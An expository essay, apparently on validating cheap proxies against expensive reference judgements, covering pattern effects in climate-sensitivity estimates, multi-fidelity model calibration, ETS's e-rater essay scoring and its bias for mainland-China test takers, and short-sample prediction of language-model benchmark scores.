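An invented planet with two halves of equal area shows how this changes λ. Suppose each degree of warming in the western half adds 1.35 W/m² to the planet's heat loss, and each degree in the eastern half adds 0.15. If the west warms by 1.25 K and the east by 0.75 K, the average warming is 1 K and the extra heat loss is 1.25 × 1.35 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 1.8 W/m², so λ is 1.8. If the two halves swap their warming, the average is still 1 K but λ is 1.2, even though the physics of each half is unchanged. The hidden variable is the share of the warming in each half, which a record of the planet's average temperature doesn't contain.

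Since the late 1970s, the tropical regions where air rises have warmed about 50% more than the tropical average, while the eastern Pacific has cooled. Full climate models simulate a different long-term pattern, with strong warming in the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean. If the models are right, the historical λ is too large for long-term use, and the sensitivity estimated from it is too low.

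### Full atmospheres over the observed sea

The problem first appeared in long runs of the full models after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. The plotted points curved away from the straight line as the warming pattern changed, and λ fell. Kyle Armour estimated in 2017 that the models' long-term sensitivity was about 26% higher than the value inferred from runs in which carbon dioxide rose gradually. But those runs do not reproduce the recent cooling of the eastern Pacific, so they are an imperfect substitute for the historical record.

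Andrews, Gregory and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for changing temperature patterns increases historical estimates of climate sensitivity*, used the observed pattern instead. They ran eight atmosphere-only models with the sea temperatures and sea ice recorded from 1871 to 2010. They held greenhouse gases and all other forcing agents constant, so F was zero and the slope of N against T gave λ directly. For six of the eight models, they could compare this λ with the one from a quadrupling run of the corresponding full model.

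In all six models, λ was larger with the observed sea temperatures than in the quadrupling runs, by an average of 0.64 W/m² per kelvin (range 0.29 to 1.04). Sensitivity was about 2 K with the observed pattern (1.6 to 2.2 K across the models) and 2.4 to 4.6 K in the quadrupling runs. Both sets of runs used the same atmosphere models, so differences in clouds between models could not have caused this gap.

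Andrews and colleagues then subtracted the gap from the λ behind the 2013 estimate. This raised the central estimate of sensitivity from 1.9 to 3.2 K and moved the 5–95% range from 0.9–5.0 K to 1.5–8.1 K. The upper end moved much further because sensitivity is the forcing divided by λ. With a forcing of 4 W/m², lowering λ from 2.8 to 2.2 raises the sensitivity by only 0.4 K, but lowering it from 1.2 to 0.6 doubles the sensitivity from 3.3 to 6.7 K. The runs with observed sea temperatures had values of λ spread almost as widely as those from the quadrupling runs. Dividing by λ compressed that spread, so their sensitivity estimates agreed closely and looked more certain than they were.

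The 2022 study by Andrews and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 models and found a smaller and less certain gap of 0.44 ± 0.47, a range that just includes zero. It also split the record at 1980. Before then, the models' historical λ was largely consistent with their long-term λ, and the two were strongly correlated across models, so checking the one-equation model against that period would have revealed little wrong with it. After 1980, the historical λ was much larger and the correlation disappeared.

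The size of the gap also depends on the sea-temperature dataset. Ships and buoys left much of the ocean unmeasured, so even researchers who want to record the hidden variable have to estimate it, and different reconstructions estimate the missing temperatures differently. When eight of the atmosphere models ran with another reconstruction, λ after 1980 was generally smaller.

A more basic disagreement is about the long-term pattern. The correction works only if the full models place future warming in roughly the right regions, and they struggle to reproduce the Pacific trends of recent decades. In a critique of the 2018 paper, Lewis (2018) pointed out that its claims rest on simulations by models from four institutions. He and Judith Curry had already argued for a smaller pattern effect. The Met Office's own note on the study, *Climate sensitivity on the rise?*, also treats the credibility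 of the simulated patterns as an open question. Reconstructions of ancient climates that had reached equilibrium provide some evidence apart from the models, since they also show strong temperature changes in the eastern Pacific.

### The dispute in 2026

Most coordinated simulations with observed sea temperatures end in 2014. Van Loon, Rugenstein and colleagues (2026) extended the estimate to 2025 in *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback*. They trained a neural network on climate simulations to predict the planet's heat loss from a map of surface temperatures, and gave it maps based on observations. They fitted a separate λ for every 30-year window. The last column below adds the sensitivity an unwary user would calculate from each λ, using the illustrative forcing of 4 W/m².

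| 30-year windows | Approximate λ | Implied sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid twentieth century, at the lowest | 1 | 4.0 K |
| About 1981–2010 to 1985–2014 | 3 | 1.3 K |
| Most recent, ending in 2025 | 2 | 2.0 K |

Atmosphere simulations that continue to 2022 also show the recent fall in λ. Van Loon and colleagues attribute much of it to warming in the subtropical northeast Pacific, and further simulations supported this. Removing the influence of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, made little difference. A satellite-based estimate also fell, but to about 1 or less, compared with 2 from the network. Van Loon and colleagues suspect an error in the forcing used in the satellite estimate.

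Five months later, Gyuleva and colleagues challenged the method behind most of these results. They took 11 historical simulations from one full model, whose λ they could calculate, and ran the model's atmosphere alone with the sea temperatures and sea ice from each. They held the forcing agents at their 1850 levels, as the standard method requires, and calculated λ again in 30-year windows. The two series should match if sea temperatures determine λ, but their average correlation was only 0.23. In the pair that agreed best, λ rose after 1975 in the atmosphere-only run, as it does in studies with observed sea temperatures, but the full simulation with the same sea temperatures showed no such trend.

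Restoring the historical forcing raised the correlation to 0.64. The mismatch was greatest between about 1940 and 2000, when air pollution was changing quickly. Gyuleva and colleagues suspect that aerosols, tiny airborne particles, are the cause. Aerosols form mainly over land and don't last long, so sea temperatures reflect only a small part of their effect. The standard method assumes that forcing agents influence λ mainly by changing the sea-temperature pattern. If aerosols also affect λ in another way, they are a second hidden variable.

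The rest of the mismatch is partly due to noise. Neighbouring 30-year windows share 29 of their years, so a chance fluctuation stays in the calculation for decades and can look like a trend. In a 4,000-year simulation with no change in forcing, Gyuleva and colleagues found 49 periods in which λ rose and 49 in which it fell, but no significant link between these periods and any pattern of surface warming. They conclude that trends in λ over less than about a century can't be distinguished from noise.

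This casts doubt on the rise and fall in the table, which also comes from 30-year windows. It casts less doubt on the gap between historical and long-term λ, which Andrews and his co-authors measured over 140 years. But they compared atmosphere-only runs with full simulations, and in the test λ was consistently larger in the atmosphere-only runs even when sea temperatures were identical. Part of the 0.64 gap may therefore come from the missing forcing and not from the pattern. The test used a single climate model, so the size of this effect in other models is unknown.

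### A discrepancy term

Statisticians have a general method for correcting a cheap simulation with a few expensive ones, which goes back to work by Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan in 2000. It writes the expensive output as a scaled version of the cheap output plus a correction:

Y_high(x) = ρ · Y_low(x) + δ(x)

Here x is the recorded inputs, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide, ρ is a scaling factor, and δ is the discrepancy, which may vary with the input. The analyst runs both models at a limited number of inputs, estimates ρ and δ, and then uses the corrected faster model everywhere else. Goh, Bingham and colleagues (2012), in *Prediction and Computer Model Calibration Using Outputs From Multi-fidelity Simulators*, set ρ to 1 and add a second calibration. They calibrate the faster simulator to the slower one and the slower one to field measurements, with a separate discrepancy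 at each step.

The analyst learns δ only from the inputs at which both models have run. Goh and colleagues treat it as a Gaussian process, a random smooth curve that takes similar values at nearby inputs and averages zero before any data arrive. The data determine the curve near the sampled inputs, but farther away the estimate of δ drifts back to zero and its uncertainty widens, leaving the simpler model's output uncorrected. The wider uncertainty helps the user recognize extrapolation but not a shift in the hidden variable, because it depends only on x. The same concentration of carbon dioxide can accompany a warm western or eastern Pacific, and the uncertainty stays narrow for both.

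More data from the old regime can make the false confidence worse. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, study surrogate models that use less computation to approximate nearly noise-free simulations, such as quantum-chemistry calculations of the energy of a group of atoms. No single setting of a surrogate's parameters matches every simulation. Standard Bayesian fitting measures only how precisely the data locate the best compromise, so the parameter variance it reports shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of simulations, even though the surrogate is still wrong. Swinburne and Perez instead find the parameter values that would reproduce each training case exactly, and keep a range wide enough to cover all of them. Applied to the climate equation, this would give a range of λ that covers every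 warming pattern in the training runs, but not necessarily a pattern outside them.

### Why the correction and the parameters compete

A discrepancy term, δ, also makes λ hard to determine. Suppose the data follow N = F − 1.8T exactly. An analyst can fit them with λ = 1.8 and no discrepancy, or with λ = 1.2 and δ = −0.6T. The two fits agree at every observed temperature, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. They can differ only outside the observed temperature range. If δ fades to zero there, as a Gaussian process does, the first gives a sensitivity of 2.2 K for a forcing of 4 W/m² and the second gives 3.3 K.

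Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, explain that the original Kennedy and O'Hagan approach has this problem in general, because it mixes the error from a wrong parameter value with the error from simplified physics. Some statisticians avoid the ambiguity by defining the true parameter as the value that brings the simplified model closest to reality. That works for a tuning parameter with no physical meaning, but the best-fitting value of a physical quantity may be far from its actual value. Li and Xiong separate the two errors by assuming that the average error from simplified physics, over some range of inputs, equals a known constant. This constant has to come from outside the calibration data. For a falling ball, an experimenter can choose it from what is known about air resistance. If the constant is unknown, the parameter is again impossible to identify.

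An alternative is to let the parameter vary with conditions. *Nonparametric Functional Calibration of Computer Models* (Brown and Atamturktur, 2017) replaces a constant parameter with a smooth function of the recorded inputs. The paper applies this to a simulation of how a material deforms, where the stress needed to start the deformation varies with temperature. It shows that holding such a parameter constant can lead a researcher to conclude that the model needs a discrepancy term when it only needs a varying parameter. The climate equation has a similar fault, since a λ that depended on the contrast between warming in the western and eastern Pacific would remove much of the apparent discrepancy in the two-halves example.

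But the function can depend only on recorded conditions, and its extra freedom makes it harder to identify. Brown and Atamturktur warn that the fitted function tends to be erratic near the edges of the sampled range, and they rely on limits from subject experts when data are scarce. To use a λ that varies, a climate forecaster would also need to predict the future contrast across the Pacific, and that prediction comes from the full climate simulations whose patterns are in dispute.

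### Short runs that screen but do not predict

A low-compute simulation can be useful for rejecting bad options even when it predicts the results of a high-compute one poorly. Fahad, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Physics–ML Multi-Fidelity Strategy for Earth System Model Parameter Optimization*. They used a model of turbulence in a rotating fluid, which represents the large-scale flow of the ocean and atmosphere but is much simpler than a full ocean model. They aimed to adjust the settings of a coarse version, with grid cells about 31 km wide, until its average flow resembled that of a version with cells about 4 km wide. The settings included drag and viscosity, which control how the flow loses energy.

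The reference judgement was the coarse model's error over the last 30 days of a 180-day run. The proxy was its error over a 30-day run, which takes a sixth of the computation. Across settings, the two errors had a correlation of about 0.37, so a straight-line prediction from the short run would account for only about 14% of the variation in the long-run error. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the settings, was slightly higher at 0.43. The short run mostly captures the flow settling down from its starting state, a period that the long-run score excludes.

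The short runs worked better for screening settings. In each of 35 repetitions with different starting flows, Fahad and colleagues ranked 24 settings by their 30-day error and took the best six. On average, 76% of these beat the default setting over 180 days. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of all 24 settings beat the default. If three-quarters did, six settings chosen at random would have done about as well on average, and Fahad and colleagues did not compare the screen with a random choice.

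The screen was part of a tuning procedure that saved a good deal of computing. The procedure's faster version came within 5% of its best improvement after 2,520 simulated days, compared with 6,660 and 7,740 for two methods that used only 180-day runs. It also differed from them in other ways, such as searching fewer settings, so the short runs may not explain all of the saving. The procedure tolerates a weak correlation because it switches to 180-day runs before choosing a final setting. This switch allows it to retest settings that looked better than they were after 30 days, but it may never give a long run to a setting that the 30-day screen underrated.

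Fahad and colleagues also ran a version in which they generated the target from known settings. All 17 searches came within 9% of the target error. Yet the solutions nearly as good as the best one had widely different values of viscosity, drag and eddy diffusivity, apparently because a change in one could make up for a change in another. The same thing can happen in full climate models. Modellers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology found that equally valid tunings of their model could give different climate sensitivities.

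## Essay-scoring software validated against human raters

In essay tests, the reference judgement is noisy as well as expensive. Two trained raters often differ by a point on the same essay, so a testing organisation that wants dependable scores has to pay at least two raters per essay. Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), used for graduate school admissions, and the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). ETS has scored essays with a program called e-rater since 1999 and added it to the GRE in 2008. The proxy is a set of text features that e-rater measures, and the reference judgement is a human rater's score from 1 to 6.

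### From features to a score

Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe the second version of the essay-scoring program e-rater. The program counts errors of grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling) and style, and divides each count by the number of words in the essay. It measures how long and how uncommon the words are. It also labels passages as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion, and uses these labels to compute one feature for organisation and another for development. Two more features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of human-scored essays on the same question.

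The score is a weighted average of these features:

score = a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ)

Each z is a standardised feature and each w is its weight. ETS usually finds the weights by regression on human scores, and chooses a and b so that the machine's scores have the same mean and spread as a human rater's on the training essays. Organisation and development generally have the largest weights.

The formula contains no word count, but length still affects the score. In a later GRE version, organisation is the number of labelled passages and development is their average length, so their product is roughly the essay's length. The error rates also favour long essays, because the program adds one to every error count. A faultless essay has a rate of 1/200 if it is 200 words long and 1/400 if it is 400 words long.

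For the GRE, ETS uses a generic model, which has the same weights for every question and omits the two topic-vocabulary features. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS's own studies, gives the evidence for this choice. In the test's issue task, people argue for a view on a general topic, and in its argument task they assess the logic of a short argument. Across the whole population of test takers, the topic features added little. The generic model's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a human rater's on issue essays, compared with 0.80 for a model that included topic vocabulary. On argument essays the figures were 0.76 and 0.79.

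### The agreement figures

In the same comparison, two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.74 on issue essays and 0.79 on argument essays. On one of the two tasks, a human score therefore agreed better with the machine than with another human. ETS then evaluated e-rater on more than 750,000 GRE essays from 2006 and 2007. It required e-rater's correlation with human scores to be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the correlation between two humans. The average machine and human scores could differ by at most 0.15 standard deviations. Overall, e-rater passed easily, with differences of 0.01 on issue essays and 0.02 on argument essays.

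A machine can correlate with a human rater more closely than a second human does without being a better judge of writing, because it adds no random error of its own. If two raters correlate at 0.74 and their errors are independent and equally large, a perfect measure of what they agree on would correlate at √0.74, or 0.86, with either one. E-rater's 0.79 therefore implies a correlation of about 0.92 with the raters' shared judgement, which leaves about 16% of the variation in that judgement unexplained. The small average gaps between machine and human scores are even weaker evidence that the machine judges writing well, because the fitting itself makes them small.

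Attali and Burstein doubted that agreement on single essays was enough to validate a scoring program. They note that a program that considers only length is clearly not valid, yet it can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. They preferred to check whether a student's scores on different essays were consistent. On pairs of school essays, e-rater's scores had a reliability of 0.59, about the same as the average of two human raters (0.58). But a student who reproduces the same memorised passages in both essays would also get consistent scores.

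Comparisons with measures outside the essay test gave mixed results. In an early study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, e-rater's scores correlated at 0.24 with trained raters' grades for the students' coursework, compared with 0.31 for one human reader of the test essays and 0.38 for two. In the later GRE evaluation, e-rater's scores generally correlated more strongly than the human raters' scores with outside measures, such as undergraduate grades and other GRE scores.

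### Mainland China

In 2012 Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared scores from human raters and the e-rater software by gender, ethnicity and country. They drew about 3,000 essays for each of the issue and argument tasks, according to Wendler and Bridgeman's summary, although a companion study drew up to 3,000 for each question. For most groups, the human and e-rater averages were nearly identical. But on issue essays from mainland China, the average was 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. The gap was smaller on argument essays. For African American test takers, e-rater's average on argument essays was lower than the human average, at about 3.1 compared with 3.3.

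Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for the cause. An earlier version of their study, which Wendler and Bridgeman summarise, used essays from 2009 and 2010, with 1,000 for each of 101 issue questions and 114 argument questions. These are some of the results for the issue task:

| Group | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | e-rater minus human, in standard deviations |
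|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| Tested in India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Tested in Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

The mean residual for mainland China was −0.45 points, but those essays were only about 4% of the issue sample, so they moved the overall average by about 0.02 points. ETS regards a difference of 0.10 or less as very small, so this shift was far too little to fail the overall test. If ETS had used the same model as the only scorer of a test held in mainland China, the average score would have been off by the full 0.45 points.

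### Memorised text and other explanations

Bridgeman and his co-authors suggest that the hidden variable is memorised text. Coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to learn long, grammatical passages that suit almost any question. These passages improve the measures of organisation, vocabulary and grammar but do little to answer the question. The generic model has no feature for relevance to the topic, and filters for off-topic essays catch only extreme cases.

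Neither of the researchers' two explanations is secure. They concluded that the cause of the gap was probably cultural, because Taiwan had almost no gap even though its test takers share a language with those in mainland China. But according to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that on the TOEFL, e-rater inflated scores for students from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea as well as mainland China. The researchers also argued that the gap was smaller on the argument task because general text is harder to fit into an argument essay. But when Ramineni and Williamson asked expert raters to review essays from mainland China, the raters found memorised "shell text" particularly common in that task, according to a passage quoted in *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on the teacher's blog TOEFL Resources.

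The accounts also differ on how human raters treat memorised text. ETS, quoted in TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes*, says they may mark it down as somewhat off topic. The raters in the 2018 study said they were trained to treat it neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. Either practice would produce a gap between human and e-rater scores if e-rater gives credit for the memorised text.

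In the expert review, five raters rescored 90 issue essays from mainland China and 313 argument essays from three groups, all chosen because their human and machine scores differed most. Many of these essays contained shell text, but a sample this small and selective does not show how much of the score gap shell text causes.

The review also suggested a different cause. Human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might believe, for example, that an essay full of serious language errors can't score above 3. A weighted average has no such ceiling, so length and good organisation can lift the score to 4 despite the errors. The issue essays from mainland China fit this description, since they were longer than average and had more language errors, but also scored higher for organisation and vocabulary. Their human scores had a standard deviation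 of 0.58, compared with at least 0.72 in every other group the study reported. A ceiling would produce this kind of bunching, although the essays may also have been more alike.

The two causes need different repairs. If raters apply a ceiling, a more flexible formula could reproduce the human scores from the existing features. If memorised text is the cause, ETS would have to add a measure of it as an input. This looks feasible, since researchers have built a program that detects shell language. *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* reports testing the program on more than 200,000 GRE essays and comparing its results with the judgement of two scoring experts.

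### Essays written to mislead the program

Well before ETS used e-rater on the GRE, it invited 27 writers to try to fool the program. They included undergraduates, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) gave the writers a description of e-rater, including the cue words it looked for, and asked for essays that it would score too high or too low.

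The writers produced 63 essays. They expected the software to overrate 30 of these, and it overrated 26 (87%), including three that it scored three or more points above the human average. They had less success getting it to underrate essays, succeeding in 10 of 24 attempts. The most effective way to inflate a score was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Essays with rambling and faulty logic were also overrated if they contained relevant words and complex sentences.

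Human raters agreed with each other about as closely on these essays as on ordinary ones. Their scores correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with those of the two raters at only 0.42 and 0.37. E-rater's score was within a point of a human's on about 65% of the essays, compared with 93% in the study of prospective graduate students. An ordinary validation sample would have contained few such essays, because people had little reason to write them before a machine did the scoring.

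ETS responded by adding flags that send repetitive or off-topic essays to human readers. Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later built a program that generates incoherent essays, and several scoring programs gave those essays high scores. Perelman acknowledges in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that ETS researchers reported a flag for such essays in 2018. Each flag came after the discovery of the trick it detects.

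### What a second reader catches

Because of the gap for mainland China, ETS decided not to let e-rater contribute to GRE scores directly. One person reads each essay, and e-rater scores it too. If the two scores differ by no more than half a point, the human score stands. If they differ by more, a second person reads the essay and the final score is the average of the two human scores. If those are more than a point apart, the essay gets a further reading. ETS expected about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second reading, so the method would save between a quarter and a third of the readings that two raters per essay would require.

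The overall figures favoured a different policy, averaging one human score with e-rater's. Bridgeman studied 5,950 people who had taken the writing test twice, and measured how often a score from one sitting was within half a point of the human score from the other. The averaged score was that close 77.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for two humans, 75.5% for one human checked by e-rater and 72.9% for one human alone. But averaging would have raised issue scores from mainland China by about 0.22 points, which the overall percentage did not show.

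The check works well against a machine error that the human reader doesn't share. It also catches some lapses by the human reader, but it leaves a small trace of the machine's bias. Suppose an essay deserves 3 and e-rater gives it 4. A human rater gives it 3 with probability 0.6, and 2 or 4 with probability 0.2 each. A first reader who gives 4 agrees with the machine, so the mistake stands. A first reader who gives 3 or 2 triggers a second reading, which is correct on average. The expected final score is

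0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.1

The check reduces a machine error of one point to a tenth of a point. It does not reduce errors that the human and the machine share, such as a tendency to overrate long essays. A half-point threshold can also miss a steady bias. If e-rater scored every essay in a group 0.45 points above the human rater, no essay would trigger a second reading, and the bias would appear only when someone averaged the score differences for that group.

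When the machine is the only scorer, there is no human score to compare with its score. The flags are the only remaining check, and an unfamiliar kind of essay passes them and receives whatever score its features produce. Aull names ACCUPLACER and WritePlacer, which include a version for learners of English, as tests in which an automated tool alone determines the writing score. The e-rater results do not measure the error of those tests, but they show that the tests' operators should check it for learners of English.

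### Language models as essay scorers

The measurements in the e-rater studies are out of date, since the GRE essays in them date from 2010 or earlier and ETS has revised the program repeatedly. Large language models can score an essay from written instructions, without a list of features chosen in advance. This removes the fixed formula but makes it harder to find out what the score depends on.

ETS researchers found that ChatGPT also scored groups differently, giving Asian American students lower scores than human raters did, according to The Hechinger Report. The older e-rater gap ran in the other direction, but it favoured test takers in mainland China, a different population, so this is not a clean reversal. Still, a correction made for one scorer can't simply be carried over to the next. A few sample essays or small changes to the instructions might reduce the bias, the article suggests.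 If so, any change to the instructions or the underlying model could also change the gap, and would need its own comparison with human scores.

Good overall agreement is still easy to obtain. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, an earlier and smaller language model, to score persuasive student essays. It did well on exact agreement, the average gap from human scores, and a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily. They nevertheless compared its scores with human scores by gender, race and ethnicity, and whether the student was learning English.

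Students can now submit essays written by a language model. ETS's *AI-Assisted Writing Implications for Automated Scoring* describes a comparison of these essays with human-written ones, using scores from both trained raters and e-rater. It describes the problem as most serious for unsupervised writing assignments. A second human reader helps little, because if the essay is good, the reader and the machine can both correctly give it a high score. The difference between their scores will then be close to zero, even though the score no longer measures the student's ability to write.

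## Short tests and small training runs that stand in for full ones

The human reader is the expensive part of the reference judgement for essays, but when developers test a language model, just generating its answers can be expensive. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, often hundreds or thousands, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites a figure of 4,200 hours of graphics-processor time for testing one large model on a single collection of benchmarks.

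Benchmark prediction shortens the test. A developer runs a new model on perhaps 50 questions and uses its answers to predict its score on the whole benchmark. The proxy is the set of right and wrong answers to those 50 questions, and the reference judgement is the full score. The developer calibrates the prediction using earlier models, called source models, which have answered every question.

### From 50 answers to a full score

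The simplest estimate does not use the source models. The developer draws a random sample of questions and reports the share that the new model gets right. For a model whose true score is 70%, the standard error with 50 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. Halving this error takes four times as many questions.

Regression on a random sample starts with the same kind of draw but weights the answers:

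predicted score = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers choose the weights that best reproduce the source models' full scores, usually by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a fit with about as many questions as source models would mostly follow chance patterns.

The anchor points method groups together questions that the same source models got right, then builds the short test from the most central question in each group. The estimate is an average of the answers, weighted by group size.

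Item response theory comes from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each question two numbers of its own, α and β:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ + β))

The source models' results determine α and β for every question. The new model's 50 answers then determine its θ, and the formula gives the model's chance of success on each question it wasn't asked. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) treats all such methods as variants of one procedure, selecting questions and then fitting a prediction to them.

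### When the new models are better than the old ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 methods for estimating a new model's benchmark score from 50 of its answers. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models on every question. They first chose three-quarters of the models at random as source models and treated the rest as new. Regression on a random sample of questions had, on average, 37% less error than the plain average. Choosing the best of 10,000 random samples increased this reduction only to 42%, so the choice of questions mattered much less than the regression.

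They then ranked the models by full score, took the bottom half as source models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. This is closer to a developer's situation when a new model may be better than all the earlier ones. The table gives average errors in percentage points for seven of the methods. The last, augmented inverse propensity weighting, is explained later.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Better models, 50 questions | Better models, 200 questions |
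|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory combined with anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

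The methods that did best on similar models were among the worst on better ones. Bowyer and colleagues found the same pattern with their own method, which picks questions that each predict the full score well and overlap little with one another. With 30 source models and a tenth of the questions, its root-mean-square error was 1.9 points for similar models and 11.4 for better ones, compared with 3.8 for the plain average. The error was still 8.6 when the source models could include everything below the top 30%.

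The ranking of the models also became less accurate. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders match exactly, fell from 0.84 to 0.51 for the method of Bowyer and colleagues, while the plain average still had a τ of 0.76. A developer who used the short test only to choose between two strong new models would therefore also have done better with the plain average.

### What the short test leaves out

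The hidden variable is the pattern of which benchmark questions the new model gets right and wrong. A regression learns which questions the source models tended to get right together, and uses this to predict the new model's results on unasked questions from its results on the asked ones. These predictions fail when the new model's pattern differs from that of the source models.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the source models differ on 600 of them but all fail the other 400. Every source model's full score is then 0.6 times its score on the 600, so a regression learns that rule. It gives the other 400 zero weight, because results that never vary can't explain differences between models. If a new model gets 90% of the 600 and 50% of the 400 right, its true score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, but the regression predicts only 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. A larger sample doesn't fix this.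 The plain average over a random sample doesn't have this bias, because the sample contains the hard questions in their true proportion on average.

This explanation fits the results of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, although they did not test it directly and real benchmarks are less extreme. Going from 50 questions to 200 reduced the regression's error on better models only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the error of the plain average more than halved. Anchor points also held up much better than regression. With anchor points, a group of questions that every source model failed still has a representative in the short test, weighted by the group's size, so a new model gets credit for solving them.

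Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured how closely each new model's arrangement of answers matched those of the source models. For one source model, the similarity is

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that each score 80% would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions by chance. If they match on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The final figure is an average over all source models.

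Almost every method except the plain average had larger errors on less similar models. With regression on a random sample, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. The researchers adjusted for the fact that scores near 0 or 100% are easier to estimate than scores near 50%. However, similarity is of limited use as a warning because calculating it exactly requires the new model's answers to the whole benchmark.

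A new model can still be similar enough to the source models for its scores to be predicted accurately. Bowyer and colleagues also removed whole families from the source models, such as all of Google's or all of Meta's, and predicted the missing family's scores. The error of their method rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points.

### A correction from the new model's own answers

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which comes from the statistics of missing data, was the only method that beat the plain average on better models. It belongs to the same family as prediction-powered estimates, which use a few expensive labels to correct a cheap grader.

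The method reverses the regression. It fits a model, g, to the new model's own 50 answers. For each question, g takes the source models' results on that question and predicts the new model's result, ŝ. Since the source models have answered everything, g can make a prediction for all N questions. For a random sample of n questions, the estimate is

estimate = s̄ + [1 / (1 + n/(N − n))] × (mean of ŝ outside the sample − mean of ŝ inside the sample)

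where s̄ is the share of the sample that the new model got right. The fraction in front equals (N − n)/N, so the formula can be rearranged as

estimate = mean of ŝ over all N questions + mean of (s − ŝ) over the sample

The first term is a calibrated average and the second is the mean residual in the sample. If g were fixed in advance, the sample's mean residual would match the whole benchmark's on average over repeated random samples, so the estimate would be unbiased however poor g was. In practice g is fitted to the same sample, which can introduce a bias, but the error still shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, a property statisticians call consistency. Regression on the source models lacks this property because its error comes from a difference between models, which more answers from the new model don't remove.

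In the invented benchmark, g would learn to predict that the new model gets about 90% of the 600 questions right and about 50% of the 400. A random sample of 50 should contain 30 of the first kind and 20 of the second. If it contains 35 and 15 instead, the new model will get about 39 right, or 78%. The predictions also average 78% inside the sample, but they average 74% over the whole benchmark. Subtracting the 4-point difference lowers the estimate to 74%. The method uses the source models only to correct for an unlucky draw of questions.

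The method can therefore remove at most a share ρ²/(1 + n/N) of the plain average's variance, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results on single questions. With a ρ of 0.5 and a very large benchmark, the variance falls by at most a quarter and the typical error by 13%. With 50 questions, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that the method reduced error by an average of 30% for similar models and 13% for better models. For the better models, it still beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 questions, the reductions were 12% for similar models and 2% for better ones.

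Asking more questions is often the simpler remedy. For better models, the plain average of 100 answers had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. For similar models, regression with 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average with 100. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt write that the plain average with twice the questions beats every other method even for similar models, but their own average errors don't support this.

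### Predictions tested on later models

Splitting the models by score is a severe test because it leaves a gap between the best source model and the worst new one. Some 2026 studies split them by date instead.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicted a model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. They then predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using five of each model's own scores and data only from models released before it. The median error was 4.83 points, slightly more than the 4.6 points for scores they had hidden at random.

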